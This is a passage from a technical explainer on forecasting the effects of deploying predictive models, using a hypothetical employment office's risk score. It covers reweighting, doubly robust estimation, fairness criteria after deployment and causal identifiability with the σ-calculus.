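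An analyst who knew these four numbers could make both forecasts without knowing anything about the caseworkers, because M includes their response. This helps when nobody records the decisions or when many people make them, as when house sellers and buyers react to price predictions on the property website Zillow. But estimating M requires records of people reacting to scores, and none exist before the first deployment, so the method is better suited to replacing one model with another. Even then, the organisation must have stored the old predictions, and other conditions must hold for the data to determine M.

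The method also assumes that the model affects each person's outcome only through that person's own prediction, and that the distribution of features stays the same. A fixed number of training places would break the first assumption, because a jobseeker's chance of a place would depend on how many other people had high scores.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also consider a graph in which the prediction affects the outcome only through a decision. M then splits into the caseworkers' response and the effect of the course. For a person with a long gap and a low score, this gives 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.58.

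*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses graphs of this kind to show that a forecast cannot change the distribution of the outcome given the action if the action carries the forecast's whole effect and no hidden common cause links the action to the outcome. Under the office's automatic rule, no single score for people with long gaps can be correct, because a score of 0.5 or more brings training and an unemployment rate of 0.40, while a lower score prevents training and leaves the rate at 0.60. A forecast that gives a rate of 0.60 without training and 0.40 with it is correct whether or not training takes place.

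Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the same notation in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which proposes a system that would estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language. They distinguish the trained predictor Q from its released output Q̃, since the surrounding software may withhold an answer, and they write a release as do(Q̃ = q). A released probability q should still be the predictor's estimate after the predictor accounts for the effect of releasing q. Bengio and colleagues note that several values may meet this condition, or none, as with the office's score for people with long gaps.

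### The distribution map

Research on performative prediction starts from a more abstract object, the distribution map, which takes a model's parameters θ to 𝒟(θ), the joint distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. The symbol 𝒟 is unrelated to the decision D. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the map does not specify how the model changes the distribution. In its basic form it also has no memory, so deploying the same model always gives the same distribution.

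The performative risk is a model's average loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, 𝒟(θ))

In this formula θ appears twice because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the data. If the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome, the office's model has an average loss of 0.224 on the old records. Once the office follows the rule strictly, the loss rises to 0.238, mainly because people with long gaps still score 0.56 while only 40% of them remain unemployed. Yet unemployment falls from 0.42 to 0.35, so an office that cares about jobs should not judge its deployment by the loss.

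Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into the loss under current conditions (here 0.224) and the change in loss from moving the distribution (here 0.014). A model can therefore achieve low risk by predicting the present population well, which they call learning, or by shifting the population towards one that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

The map is useful because it covers effects of any kind. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts defaults. Customers with high predicted risk may get higher interest rates, which make default more likely. Customers may also change their payment habits to improve their scores. A single map can include both effects, whereas a soft intervention on the interest rate covers only the first.

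The drawback of this generality is that the map alone is not enough to work out 𝒟(θ) for a model that nobody has deployed. The map also assumes that people use the model in a fixed way. If the office kept its model but raised the threshold to 0.6, nobody would qualify for training and unemployment would be 0.45. The office would then need a new map, because θ would be unchanged.

The four descriptions differ in what they make easy to express, but they all give the same joint distribution of X and Y under three conditions. The distribution of features and the mechanism for Y must stay as they were, the score must affect outcomes only through the decision, and staff behaviour must be the same in all four descriptions.

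| Description | What changes | What it expresses best | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft intervention on the decision | The mechanism for D | A new rule that nobody has tried | Misses other effects of the score |
| New arrow from score to decision | The inputs to D | Changes to the model with the staff's response held fixed, or the reverse | Needs a description of that response |
| Hard intervention on each prediction | The value of R for each person | Effects of predictions when nobody records the decisions | Needs evidence of how people react to predictions |
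| Distribution map | The whole distribution of X and Y | Effects by any route, including changes in people's features | Gives no forecast without further assumptions |

The first two are the natural choices for the office's first deployment, because management knows the rule, the old records contain decisions and outcomes, and no jobseeker has received a score yet.

### When one symbol has two meanings

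Machine-learning papers often use Y for whatever the model predicts, which can be confusing once the model is deployed. Hu and colleagues state in a footnote that their Yₖ is the recorded label in distributions before the intervention and the classifier's prediction in distributions after it. This works in their setting because the label is itself a decision, such as whether a bank granted a loan. People made that decision before deployment and a classifier makes it afterwards, so deployment changes the mechanism of a single variable.

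The same convention would be misleading if the label were an outcome. Suppose the employment office used Y both for being unemployed after a year and for the model's yes-or-no prediction of it. Among people with long gaps, P(Y = 1) would be 0.56 before deployment and 1 afterwards, because the model scores all of them above the threshold. A reader could conclude that the deployment had left everyone in the group unemployed, when the actual unemployment rate would be 0.40.

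The choice of label also determines what counts as an error. In Hu and colleagues' formula, the classification error after deployment combines the new distribution of features with the old distribution of decisions given those features. It measures how often the classifier's decisions would differ from those of past decision-makers for the new population, not whether its decisions turn out well. If the employment office fitted a classifier to minimize errors in predicting its caseworkers' decisions, the classifier would refuse training to everyone, because caseworkers gave training to fewer than half of the people in each group. Its decisions would match theirs in 70% of cases, and deploying it would raise unemployment from 0.42 to 0.45.

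## How can the effects of a deployment be calculated before it happens?

The employment office can forecast its unemployment rate because the new rule replaces one mechanism and leaves the others as they were. The old records contain everything else the office needs for the forecast. The office starts from the distribution in those records, swaps in the new probabilities of training, and adds up the results.

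### Replacing one factor

1. Write the pre-deployment distribution in causal order, with one factor per variable:

P_pre(x, d, y) = P(x) × P_pre(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

2. Replace the factor for the decision and keep the other two:

P_post(x, d, y) = P(x) × P_post(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

3. Set y = 1 and sum over all combinations of features and decisions:

P_post(Y = 1) = Σₓ Σ_d P(x) × P_post(d | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, d)

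The second step relies on autonomy, the assumption that the new rule changes P(d | x) but leaves P(x) and P(y | x, d) unchanged. Hu and colleagues derive their post-deployment distributions the same way.

| Long gap | Training | P(x) | Old P(d given x) | New P(d given x) | P(Y = 1 given x, d) | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
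| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | | | | | 0.42 | 0.35 |

This is Pearl's averaging formula, except that it uses each group's rate from the old records instead of the rate that a hard intervention would produce in that group. This substitution is valid only if training and unemployment have no hidden common cause.

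The new distribution also shows who gains and who loses. Among people with long gaps, the unemployment rate after a year falls from 0.56 to 0.40, so 80 fewer of them are unemployed. Among people without long gaps, it rises from 0.28 to 0.30, so 10 more are unemployed, because 200 people in this group lose a training place that helped a little. The difference between the groups shrinks from 28 percentage points to 10.

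A variable's own distribution can change even when its factor is kept. If everyone who takes the course gets a certificate, the rule leaves that link unchanged, but the share of jobseekers with a certificate rises from 30% to 50%.

### Reweighting the old records

The office can reach the same figure without estimating any unemployment rates by group. It gives each old record a weight equal to the new probability of that person's decision divided by the old one:

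w = P_post(d | x) / P_pre(d | x)

The record of an untrained person without a long gap gets a weight of 1 / 0.60, or 1.67. The record of a trained person with a long gap gets 1 / 0.20, or 5. All other records get 0, because those decisions would never occur under the new rule. The 300 records in the first group now stand for 500 people, of whom 150 are unemployed. The 100 records in the second group stand for another 500, of whom 200 are unemployed, which brings the total to 350 unemployed people in 1,000.

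*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of how a search engine places advertisements, derives this method from the factorised distribution. Dividing the new distribution by the old one cancels every factor they share, leaving only the ratio of the new factor to the one it replaced. The search engine's analysts could therefore estimate how many clicks a new scoring model would have brought, even without knowing how users decide what to click.

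The disadvantage is that the forecast is noisy, because each trained person with a long gap counts five times. If one more of those 100 people had stayed unemployed, the forecast would have risen by half a percentage point. If the 1,000 records are a random sample of jobseekers, a 95% interval for the forecast runs from about 0.30 to 0.40, and these 100 people account for roughly three quarters of the forecast's variance. The interval for the old rate of 0.42 is a little over half as wide, because all 1,000 records count equally.

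The problem grows as the new rule moves further from past practice. If caseworkers had trained only 5 of the 500 people with long gaps, each of the five would have a weight of 100, and one person's luck would move the forecast by ten points.

One remedy is to discard records whose weights exceed some limit and treat the outcomes of the people they represented as unknown. With a limit of 4, the office would discard the records of the 100 trained people with long gaps. The remaining records contribute 0.15 to the unemployment rate, and the half of the population with no usable records contributes anything from 0 to 0.50, so the forecast becomes a range from 0.15 to 0.65. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* recommends checking why the range is wide. If the main cause is discarded records, the organisation needs a different kind of data, such as a trial that trains more people with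 long gaps. If it is sampling error, more data of the same kind is enough.

### Doubly robust estimation

With a single yes-or-no feature, the two methods give identical answers. A real employment service records dozens of features, and few people share the same combination of them, so an analyst has to fit statistical models. The replacement formula requires a model of outcomes given features and decisions. Reweighting requires a model of past decisions, which estimates each person's probability of treatment (the propensity score). *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) argues that past decisions are usually easier to model than outcomes. That is plausible for a website whose own software made the decisions, but less so for caseworkers, who don't write down all their reasons.

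Doubly robust estimation uses both models:

1. Predict everyone's outcome under the new rule with the outcome model, and take the average.
2. Subtract the model's prediction from the recorded outcome in each old record, and average these errors with the weights w.
3. Add the average error to the average prediction.

Suppose the office's analyst fits an outcome model that leaves out employment gaps. It predicts a rate of 0.30 with training and 0.471 without. The rule assigns training to half of the jobseekers, so the model's forecast is 0.386. The weighted records show that the model's prediction is 17 percentage points too high for untrained people without long gaps and 10 points too low for trained people with them. Each group makes up half of the population, so the average correction is −0.036, and adding it to the forecast gives 0.35.

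The method also works if the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong. For example, the analyst might wrongly believe that caseworkers trained 30% of each group. The resulting weights multiply errors that average zero, so they don't bias the estimate.

| Outcome model | Model of past decisions | Outcome model alone | Reweighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
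| Ignores gaps | Right | 0.386 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Right | Ignores gaps | 0.350 | 0.262 | 0.350 |
| Ignores gaps | Ignores gaps | 0.386 | 0.262 | 0.346 |

The last figure is nearly right only by luck. Nothing guarantees a good answer when both models are wrong.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, report that the doubly robust method improved on existing techniques throughout their experiments, and they expected it to become common practice. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, are more cautious. In very large samples, the method is guaranteed to be accurate if either of its two models is correct, but they tested smaller samples. In simulations with 500 records and a true effect of 1, the method's typical error was 0.11 when treated and untreated people had similar features. When the features differed so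 much that some people had almost no chance of receiving one of the treatments, the error rose to 0.47 even with both models correct. With a correct model of past decisions and a wrong outcome model, it reached 2.11, about twice the error from using the wrong outcome model alone. The correction divides by the propensity score, so a very small score magnifies the outcome model's errors.

Leaving out people with propensity scores below 0.05 or above 0.95 reduced that error from 2.11 to 0.19. The treatment had the same effect on everyone in these simulations, so leaving people out did not change the correct answer. In the employment office, leaving people out would change the answer, because the course helps some people much more than others. Yang and colleagues advise analysts to check first for overlap, meaning that past decision-makers sometimes made each decision for each kind of person.

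### Putting an interval around the forecast

Schmidt and Wikle (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects*, study how to measure the uncertainty in such forecasts accurately. A Bayesian analyst draws many plausible versions of the outcome model and applies the replacement formula to each, which gives a spread of forecasts. This spread can have the wrong centre or width. Flexible models smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, and smoothing that suits the outcome model can distort the overall average. Schmidt and Wikle add a doubly robust correction to each draw, with random weights on the records. They prove that in large samples, and under conditions on the models and the intervention, a 95% interval then contains the true value about 95% of the time.

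Forecasting the effect of a rule fixed in advance, such as the office's, requires that every kind of person had a past chance of treatment well away from 0 and 1. The requirement is weaker for a policy that adjusts existing practice. Suppose the office only doubled each person's odds of training, perhaps by reminding caseworkers about the course. The training rate would rise from 40% to 57% among people without long gaps and from 20% to 33% among people with them. No weight would exceed 1.67, and doubling the odds could never produce a weight above 2, however rare training had been. The forecast would be more precise than the one for the office's rule, but unemployment would be higher, at a rate of 0.402.

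### Five assumptions and where they enter

Zezulka and Genin prove a theorem that states when the replacement formula gives the right answer. They include a group attribute A, such as gender, so that the formula forecasts the rate in each group:

P_post(y | a) = Σₓ Σ_d P_pre(y | a, x, d) × P_pre(x | a) × P_post(d | a, x)

The first two factors come from old records and the third from the proposed rule. The proof uses potential outcomes. A person's potential outcome Yᵈ is the outcome the person would have if the decision were d, whatever the actual decision is.

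| Assumption | What it requires in the employment office | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A trained person's recorded outcome is her outcome with training, before and after deployment | Moving between recorded and potential outcomes |
| Unconfoundedness | Among people with the same recorded features, training is unrelated to potential outcomes, before and after deployment | Treating the trained as typical of everyone with their features |
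| No unprecedented decisions | Caseworkers sometimes made every decision that the rule will make for each kind of person | Looking up the outcome rate, which would otherwise not exist |
| Stable conditional effects | People with given features would do as well with training, and as well without it, as before | Using old outcome rates after deployment |
| No feedback | The mix of people who register stays the same | Using the old P(x given a) |

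The proof begins by splitting the post-deployment rate into three factors, which is always possible. No feedback then allows the old distribution of features to replace the new one. The remaining task is to show that the new outcome rate for each combination of features and decision equals the old one, and this takes five steps:

P_post(Y = y | a, x, d)

= P_post(Yᵈ = y | a, x, d), by consistency

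= P_post(Yᵈ = y | a, x), by unconfoundedness after deployment

= P_pre(Yᵈ = y | a, x), by stable conditional effects

= P_pre(Yᵈ = y | a, x, d), by unconfoundedness before deployment

= P_pre(Y = y | a, x, d), by consistency

The calculation assumes unconfoundedness both for the caseworkers' decisions before deployment and for the algorithm's decisions after it. Zezulka and Genin remark that the assumption holds by design when an algorithm makes the decisions automatically, but this only covers the period after deployment. If the caseworkers gave places to the keenest people, automating later decisions does not fix the earlier records.

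The fourth assumption requires more than its name suggests. If a weak job market raised unemployment by five percentage points among both the trained and the untrained, the effect of training would be the same, but the forecast would be five points too low. Zezulka and Genin answer that they aim to isolate the effect of the policy with everything else held equal, not to predict the economy.

### The Swiss study

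Zezulka and Genin applied the method to the Swiss records from 2003. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, since assignment practices differ between language regions, and removed people who had found work before a programme would plausibly have started. The records did not distinguish these people from those assigned to no programme, so including them would have made "no programme" look better than it was. These restrictions left 64,296 jobseekers. Zezulka and Genin used half of them to fit models and made forecasts for the other 32,148.

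About three quarters of the jobseekers entered no programme. The rest entered vocational training, a computer course, a language course, a job-search programme, an employment programme or personality training. The outcome was twelve continuous months of unemployment after the programme began.

The study used doubly robust machine learning to estimate each person's risk of long-term unemployment under all seven options. To make unconfoundedness more plausible, the models included information about each caseworker and the caseworker's rating of the client's employability. Vocational and computer courses were the most effective programmes. Language courses lowered the risk by about 5 percentage points on average, and personality training by about 2.

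Zezulka and Genin then fitted their three risk scores, one unconstrained and two constrained, without the caseworker information, which would not be available at registration. One constraint, statistical parity, gives women and men similar scores. The other, equal opportunity, aims to identify equal shares of the women and men who will become long-term unemployed. All three scores were right about 64% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, the unconstrained score labelled a larger share of women than men as high-risk, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. The parity constraint reduced the gap to 4.1 points.

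Each score produced a Flemish-style and an Austrian-style priority list, and each list was combined with either the best remaining programmes or random ones. Under the caseworkers' actual decisions, 41.4% became long-term unemployed, and the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. The forecasts below give the overall rate in per cent and the gender gap in percentage points.

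| Priority list | Programme | Places | Overall rate, unconstrained score | Gap, unconstrained | Gap, statistical parity | Gap, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish | Best | As in 2003 | 38.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Flemish | Random | As in 2003 | 40.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Austrian | Best | As in 2003 | 38.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Austrian | Random | As in 2003 | 40.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
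| Flemish | Best | Five times as many | 34.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Flemish | Random | Five times as many | 38.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Austrian | Best | Five times as many | 34.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Austrian | Random | Five times as many | 38.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The unconstrained score gave the smallest gender gap in every row. Women's actual risk was higher, so a score that reflects it gives them more places on effective courses. The constrained scores divide those places about equally, so both groups improve by similar amounts. With the Flemish list and the best available programme, the unconstrained score lowered women's rate by 3.2 points, from 43.6% to 40.4%, and men's by 2.5, from 39.7% to 37.2%. Under equal opportunity, women's rate fell by 2.7 points and men's by 2.9, so the gap grew slightly.

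The best courses, vocational and computer, together had 869 places for the 32,148 people in the test half, so even a very different queue could not change much. With five times as many places, the order of the queue mattered more, and the gap ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 points depending on the score.

This result fits a distinction in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) between action fairness, which concerns whether a policy treats groups alike, and outcome fairness, which concerns whether its consequences are equitable. Equal treatment need not produce equal outcomes if the groups start from different positions. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which also allocates Swiss jobseekers to programmes, aims for allocations that are independent of sensitive attributes. An organisation that wants to narrow a gap in outcomes may instead need allocations that depend on those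 attributes.

The forecasts give little support to the abstract's claim that constrained scores also undermine efforts to lower overall unemployment, since the overall rates in the appendix differ by at most 0.1 points between scores. They better support the finding on the Austrian plan. Its supporters argued that concentrating on people at medium risk would be more efficient, but in the forecasts the plan never did visibly better than the Flemish list. Choosing programmes well mattered more than the choice of list or score, lowering the overall rate by about 1.5 points with the actual number of places and by 3.7 with five times as many.

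Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects, so the increase in the gap from 3.9 to 4.1 points is too small to mean much. Each effective course had enrolled only one or two per cent of the jobseekers, so the doubly robust weights for those courses were typically large, and Yang and colleagues found the method least reliable when weights are large. The "best programme" forecasts are probably too optimistic as well, because the simulation picks the option with the lowest estimated risk and counts that estimate as the result, even though some of those estimates will be low by chance.

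### Fairness criteria after deployment

The constraints in the Swiss study apply to scores in old data. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) ask whether a score that meets such a constraint during training will still meet it once people use the score to make decisions. They assume that only the decisions change, while the population and everyone's potential outcomes stay the same.

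A model that satisfies statistical parity before deployment still satisfies it afterward, because statistical parity compares scores between groups and does not involve outcomes. The model may no longer satisfy two other common fairness criteria, sufficiency and separation. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. Separation requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. Both depend on recorded outcomes, and deployment changes the mixture of treated and untreated results in those records.

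Suppose women and men in the employment office have identical rates for each combination of employment gap and training, and caseworkers used to treat them alike. High scorers in both groups then have a rate of 0.56, so the model satisfies sufficiency. After deployment, caseworkers send all the men with long gaps to training but excuse a random half of the women, because the course hours clash with childcare. The rate among high scorers is now 0.40 for men and 0.50 for women, so the model no longer satisfies sufficiency, even though it hasn't changed.

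Zezulka and Genin describe the result more strongly, writing that meeting sufficiency or separation when the model is trained "necessitates" violating it after deployment. Mishler and Dalmasso prove only that predictive values and error rates may change, and that a criterion met at first will fail if they change differently for the two groups. If the office sent all women and men with long gaps to training, for example, the rate would fall to 0.40 for both and sufficiency would still hold. In most real deployments, a criterion would continue to hold exactly only by coincidence.

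A violation can also result from an improvement in people's outcomes. In one of Mishler and Dalmasso's simulations, a model predicts from income whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants do, and a loan multiplies their odds by ten. Lenders then approve more loans for low-income applicants in the poorer of two groups. If their approval rate rose from 30% to 90%, the share of these applicants who did not become homeowners would fall from 55% to 24%. Because more of this group's members would own homes, the model's negative predictions would be wrong far more often for them than for the other group, which violates sufficiency.

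Mishler and Dalmasso recommend criteria based on potential outcomes, such as the rate that would occur without treatment. In the office, this rate is 0.60 for people with long gaps and 0.30 for the others, and changing who gets training does not alter it. Such criteria stay stable after deployment as long as the population does. The office still has to estimate these rates from records in which some people had training, so it must again assume unconfoundedness.

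Even a stable criterion for the score cannot show whether a deployment will widen or narrow a gap in outcomes. Zezulka and Genin's workshop paper gives the example of an invented employment service whose training programme has places for about 40% of its clients. More women than men have care obligations, which raise the risk of long-term unemployment, and the gender gap in long-term unemployment is 12 points. The service fits one risk score, which it could use in two ways. Giving places to the clients at highest risk would cut the gap to 4 points, while giving them to those at middle risk would increase it to 17. The overall rate of long-term unemployment would be about 50% under both policies, because the programme helps everyone equally. Both policies use the same score, so any test of the score alone would give the same result for each.

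## When do the existing data fail to determine the effect?

The employment office's forecast of 0.35 depends on two conditions. The records must include everything that influenced both who received training and who found work, and for every kind of jobseeker, caseworkers must sometimes have made the decision that the new rule will make. If either condition fails, the old records are compatible with several unemployment rates, and more records of the same kind will not show which one is right.

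### Identical records, different results

Suppose again that the course has no effect on people with long gaps, and that caseworkers gave this group's 100 places to its 100 keen members. The keen members' unemployment rate is 0.40 with or without training, and the rate for the rest of the group is 0.60. Among people without long gaps, caseworkers chose trainees at random and the course works as before.

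| | Random choice, course works | Keen people chosen, course useless for long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate, long gap and training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recorded rate, long gap and no training | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Forecast for the new rule | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| True rate under the rule, long gaps | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| True rate under the rule, everyone | 0.35 | 0.43 |

In the right-hand column, the rule sends 400 less keen people to a course that does nothing for them, so the unemployment rate among people with long gaps stays at 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.56. The rule also takes 200 places away from people without long gaps, whom the course helped a little, so overall unemployment rises from 0.42 to 0.43, although management expected it to fall to 0.35.

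An effect is identifiable if the data and the causal graph together allow only one value for it. Once the graph includes keenness as a hidden common cause, the effect of the office's rule is not identifiable, because the two columns fit the same graph and records but give different values for it. Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, describe constructing such a pair as the conventional way to prove that an effect is not identifiable.

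The data can sometimes determine an intervention's effect even when there are hidden common causes. Shpitser and Pearl cite a test for hard interventions on a single variable. The data determine the intervention's effect on all the other variables if and only if no chain of hidden common causes connects the target to one of its direct effects. The office fails this test because keenness is a hidden common cause of training and unemployment, and training directly affects unemployment.

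The office could determine the effect from its existing data if the course worked only through a certificate that employers value. Some trainees would also have to miss out on the certificate, some non-trainees would have to earn it elsewhere, and keenness could have no influence on who earned it. The office could then estimate how training changes the chance of earning a certificate, and separately how a certificate changes the chance of getting a job among people with the same training and employment history. But keen people probably pass more exams, so the office could not safely rely on this method.

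### Reading independence from a graph

With more variables, an analyst needs a systematic way to find out whether the data determine an effect. The usual tool is d-separation, a test that finds independent variables from the arrows alone. A set of variables W d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows on the path point. W blocks a path if the path contains a variable M that meets either of these conditions:

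- M is in W, and the path passes through it as a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B).
- Arrows enter M from both sides (A → M ← B), and W contains neither M nor any of its direct or indirect effects.

If W d-separates two variables, they are independent given W in every model with that graph. The second condition is needed because knowing a common effect can make its causes dependent. For example, learning that someone with good prospects is still unemployed after a year makes it more likely that she had no training.

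### The three rules of the σ-calculus

Correa and Bareinboim's σ-calculus uses d-separation to establish when a probability under one mechanism equals a probability under another. Let σ and σ′ be two mechanisms for the decision D, such as the office's new rule and the caseworkers' old practice, and let G_σ and G_σ′ be the corresponding graphs. When only one variable's mechanism changes, the rules are as follows.

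Rule 1 lets the analyst drop an irrelevant observation T:

P(y | w, t; σ) = P(y | w; σ)

if W d-separates Y from T in G_σ.

Rule 2 lets the analyst switch mechanisms when the decision is known:

P(y | d, w; σ) = P(y | d, w; σ′)

if W d-separates Y from D in both graphs after the analyst deletes all arrows out of D. This deletion removes the effects of the decision itself, so any path that remains open makes D and Y dependent for some other reason, such as a common cause.

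Rule 3 lets the analyst switch mechanisms when the decision is unknown:

P(y | w; σ) = P(y | w; σ′)

if W d-separates Y from D in both graphs after the analyst deletes all arrows into D. (If D directly or indirectly affects something in W, those arrows must stay.) This rule mostly applies to variables that the decision does not affect.

The full versions cover several variables at once and allow other interventions to be in force at the same time.

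For the office's rule, and without a hidden common cause, the derivation has four steps:

1. Probability theory alone gives P(y; σ) = Σₓ Σ_d P(y | d, x; σ) × P(d | x; σ) × P(x; σ).
2. Rule 2 replaces P(y | d, x; σ) with P(y | d, x) from the old records. Once the arrow from D to Y is gone, the only path between them is D ← X → Y, and X blocks it in both graphs.
3. Rule 3 replaces P(x; σ) with P(x). Once the arrow from X to D is gone, the only path between them is D → Y ← X. It is blocked because both arrows enter Y.
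4. The remaining factor, P(d | x; σ), is the office's new rule.

The result is the replacement formula. The second step fails if keenness affects both training and unemployment, because the path D ← keenness → Y is then open in the old graph and the analyst cannot block it without data on keenness.

### Why both graphs matter

The path through keenness exists only in the old graph, because a computer that applies the new rule does not use keenness. An analyst who checked only the new graph would accept the second step and forecast 0.35.

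Checking only the old graph can also lead to mistakes, as Correa and Bareinboim's tutoring example shows. When tutoring was voluntary, it depended on motivation, so comparing equally motivated students was enough to control for the common cause. Under the new policy, all tutored students have low previous grades, which also affect their final grades. So they will tend to do worse than equally motivated tutored students in the old records, even if tutoring works as well as before. In the new graph, the path from tutoring through previous grades to final grades is open, so the analyst has to compare students who match on both previous grades and motivation.

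Pearl's do-calculus, an older set of three rules for hard interventions, needs only one graph per rule because a hard intervention only deletes arrows, and deleting arrows never opens a path. If all interventions are hard or idle, the σ-calculus reduces to the do-calculus.

The two systems also differ in what they take as known. Under the office's rule, half of all jobseekers still have a long gap, but everyone in training has one. Rule 3 keeps the share among all jobseekers unchanged but doesn't determine the share among those in training. Under do(D = 1), the two shares are equal because everyone is in training.

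### What σ-IDENTIFY does

The rules can check a derivation, but they do not show how to find one. Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm σ-IDENTIFY searches for a formula automatically. Its inputs are a causal graph, a description of the new mechanism and a list of available datasets, some of which may come from experiments. For an unconditional effect, such as the office's overall unemployment rate, it works as follows:

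1. Draw the new graph and discard every variable that does not influence the outcome in it.
2. Sort the remaining variables into groups, putting two variables together if a chain of hidden common causes connects them. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per group.
3. For each changed variable, insert the new mechanism.
4. For every other group, try to compute its factor from each dataset in which nobody intervened on the variables in that group.
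5. If any factor is still missing, report failure. Otherwise multiply the factors and add up the results.

In the office example, the new graph has three groups with one variable each. The algorithm takes P(x) from the records and inserts the new rule for D. If D and Y have no hidden common cause, it also takes P(y | x, d) from the records. If keenness is a hidden common cause, D and Y belong to one group in the old graph, and the old records determine only their joint factor. The algorithm cannot extract the part for Y because D also affects Y directly, so it reports failure.

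The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of datasets times the fourth power of the number of variables, so doubling the number of variables makes the worst case about sixteen times slower.

### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if every formula it returns is correct. It is complete if it fails only when no formula exists, so when a complete method fails, the analyst needs new data or stronger assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl found that an algorithm Tian published in 2004 was unsound because it could return a formula for an effect that the data did not determine.

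In the paper that introduced the σ-calculus, Correa and Bareinboim proved that its rules and σ-IDENTIFY are sound. They had already proved a completeness result for non-experimental data in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (2019), which treats the system before and after an intervention as two populations that differ only in the changed mechanisms. That proof implies that Tian's 2008 condition for identifying sequential plans is necessary as well as sufficient.

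Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, proved that the σ-calculus is complete even when the data combine several populations and experiments. They also showed that the data determine the result of a soft intervention exactly when they determine the joint distribution, under the corresponding hard interventions, of the outcome and every unchanged variable that influences it in the new graph.

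This theorem explains the earlier puzzle about the plan with two treatments and a measurement between them. If the planner fixes both treatments in advance, the analyst needs only the distribution of the outcome, which the data determine. But if the second treatment depends on the measurement, the analyst needs the joint distribution of the measurement and the outcome, and the data do not determine that.

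Whether the do-calculus is complete depends on the kind of data available. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms that it is complete for the standard problems, including the one in which a single dataset covers all the observed variables. The paper then gives an example with four observed variables and three datasets, each covering only two of them. Together the datasets determine the joint distribution of another pair, but no sequence of do-calculus and probability rules derives it. The paper's definition of a derivation excludes steps that introduce new quantities, so a derivation might exist under a broader definition. The employment office is unaffected because all its variables are in one table. An agency that can't link its training records to its unemployment records could have this problem.

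These theorems also assume unlimited data. Bynum and colleagues propose a more practical test, which they call computational identifiability. The analyst chooses a range of plausible causal models, a sample size and an acceptable error. A computer then searches for an estimator that stays within that error with high probability. The result depends on which models the analyst considers plausible.

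### Decisions without precedent

Overlap fails if caseworkers never made a decision that the new rule will make. The neighbouring office has the same kind of jobseekers but never trains people with long gaps, 60% of whom are still unemployed after a year. If that office adopts the new rule, its records don't show how these people will do with training. Their unemployment rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the forecast for all jobseekers runs from 0.15 to 0.65, the same range as when the first office discards its heavily weighted records. The neighbouring office's current rate of 0.44 falls inside this range, so the range does not show whether the rule would help.

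Statistical software may still return a single number. In this office's records, training lowers the rate by 5 percentage points among people without long gaps, and among untrained people, the rate is 30 points higher for those with long gaps. A regression that adds these two effects fits the records perfectly and predicts a rate of 0.55 for trained people with long gaps, which makes the overall forecast 0.425. If the course helps people with long gaps as much as it appears to in the first office's table, the true figure is 0.35. The regression assumes that training has the same effect on everyone, and we can't test that assumption with these records.

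A strict rule can destroy overlap. Once the first office has applied its rule for a year, everyone with a long gap in its new records will have been trained, and no one else will have. The office could make its original forecast only because its caseworkers had treated similar people differently.

### Predictions that never vary

The same problem affects forecasts that treat the prediction as the cause. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study M(x, ŷ), the expected outcome for a person with features x if the model's prediction is set to ŷ. They prove that M is not identifiable from records collected under a deterministic model if predictions affect outcomes and can take more than one value. A deterministic model gives everyone with the same features the same prediction, so a formula that ignores the prediction can fit the records as well as the correct one.

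In the first office, everyone with a long gap scores 0.56, and under the strict rule 40% of them stay unemployed. The post-deployment records fit two possibilities: the rate would be 40% with any score, or a low score would have kept these people out of training and left the rate at 60%.

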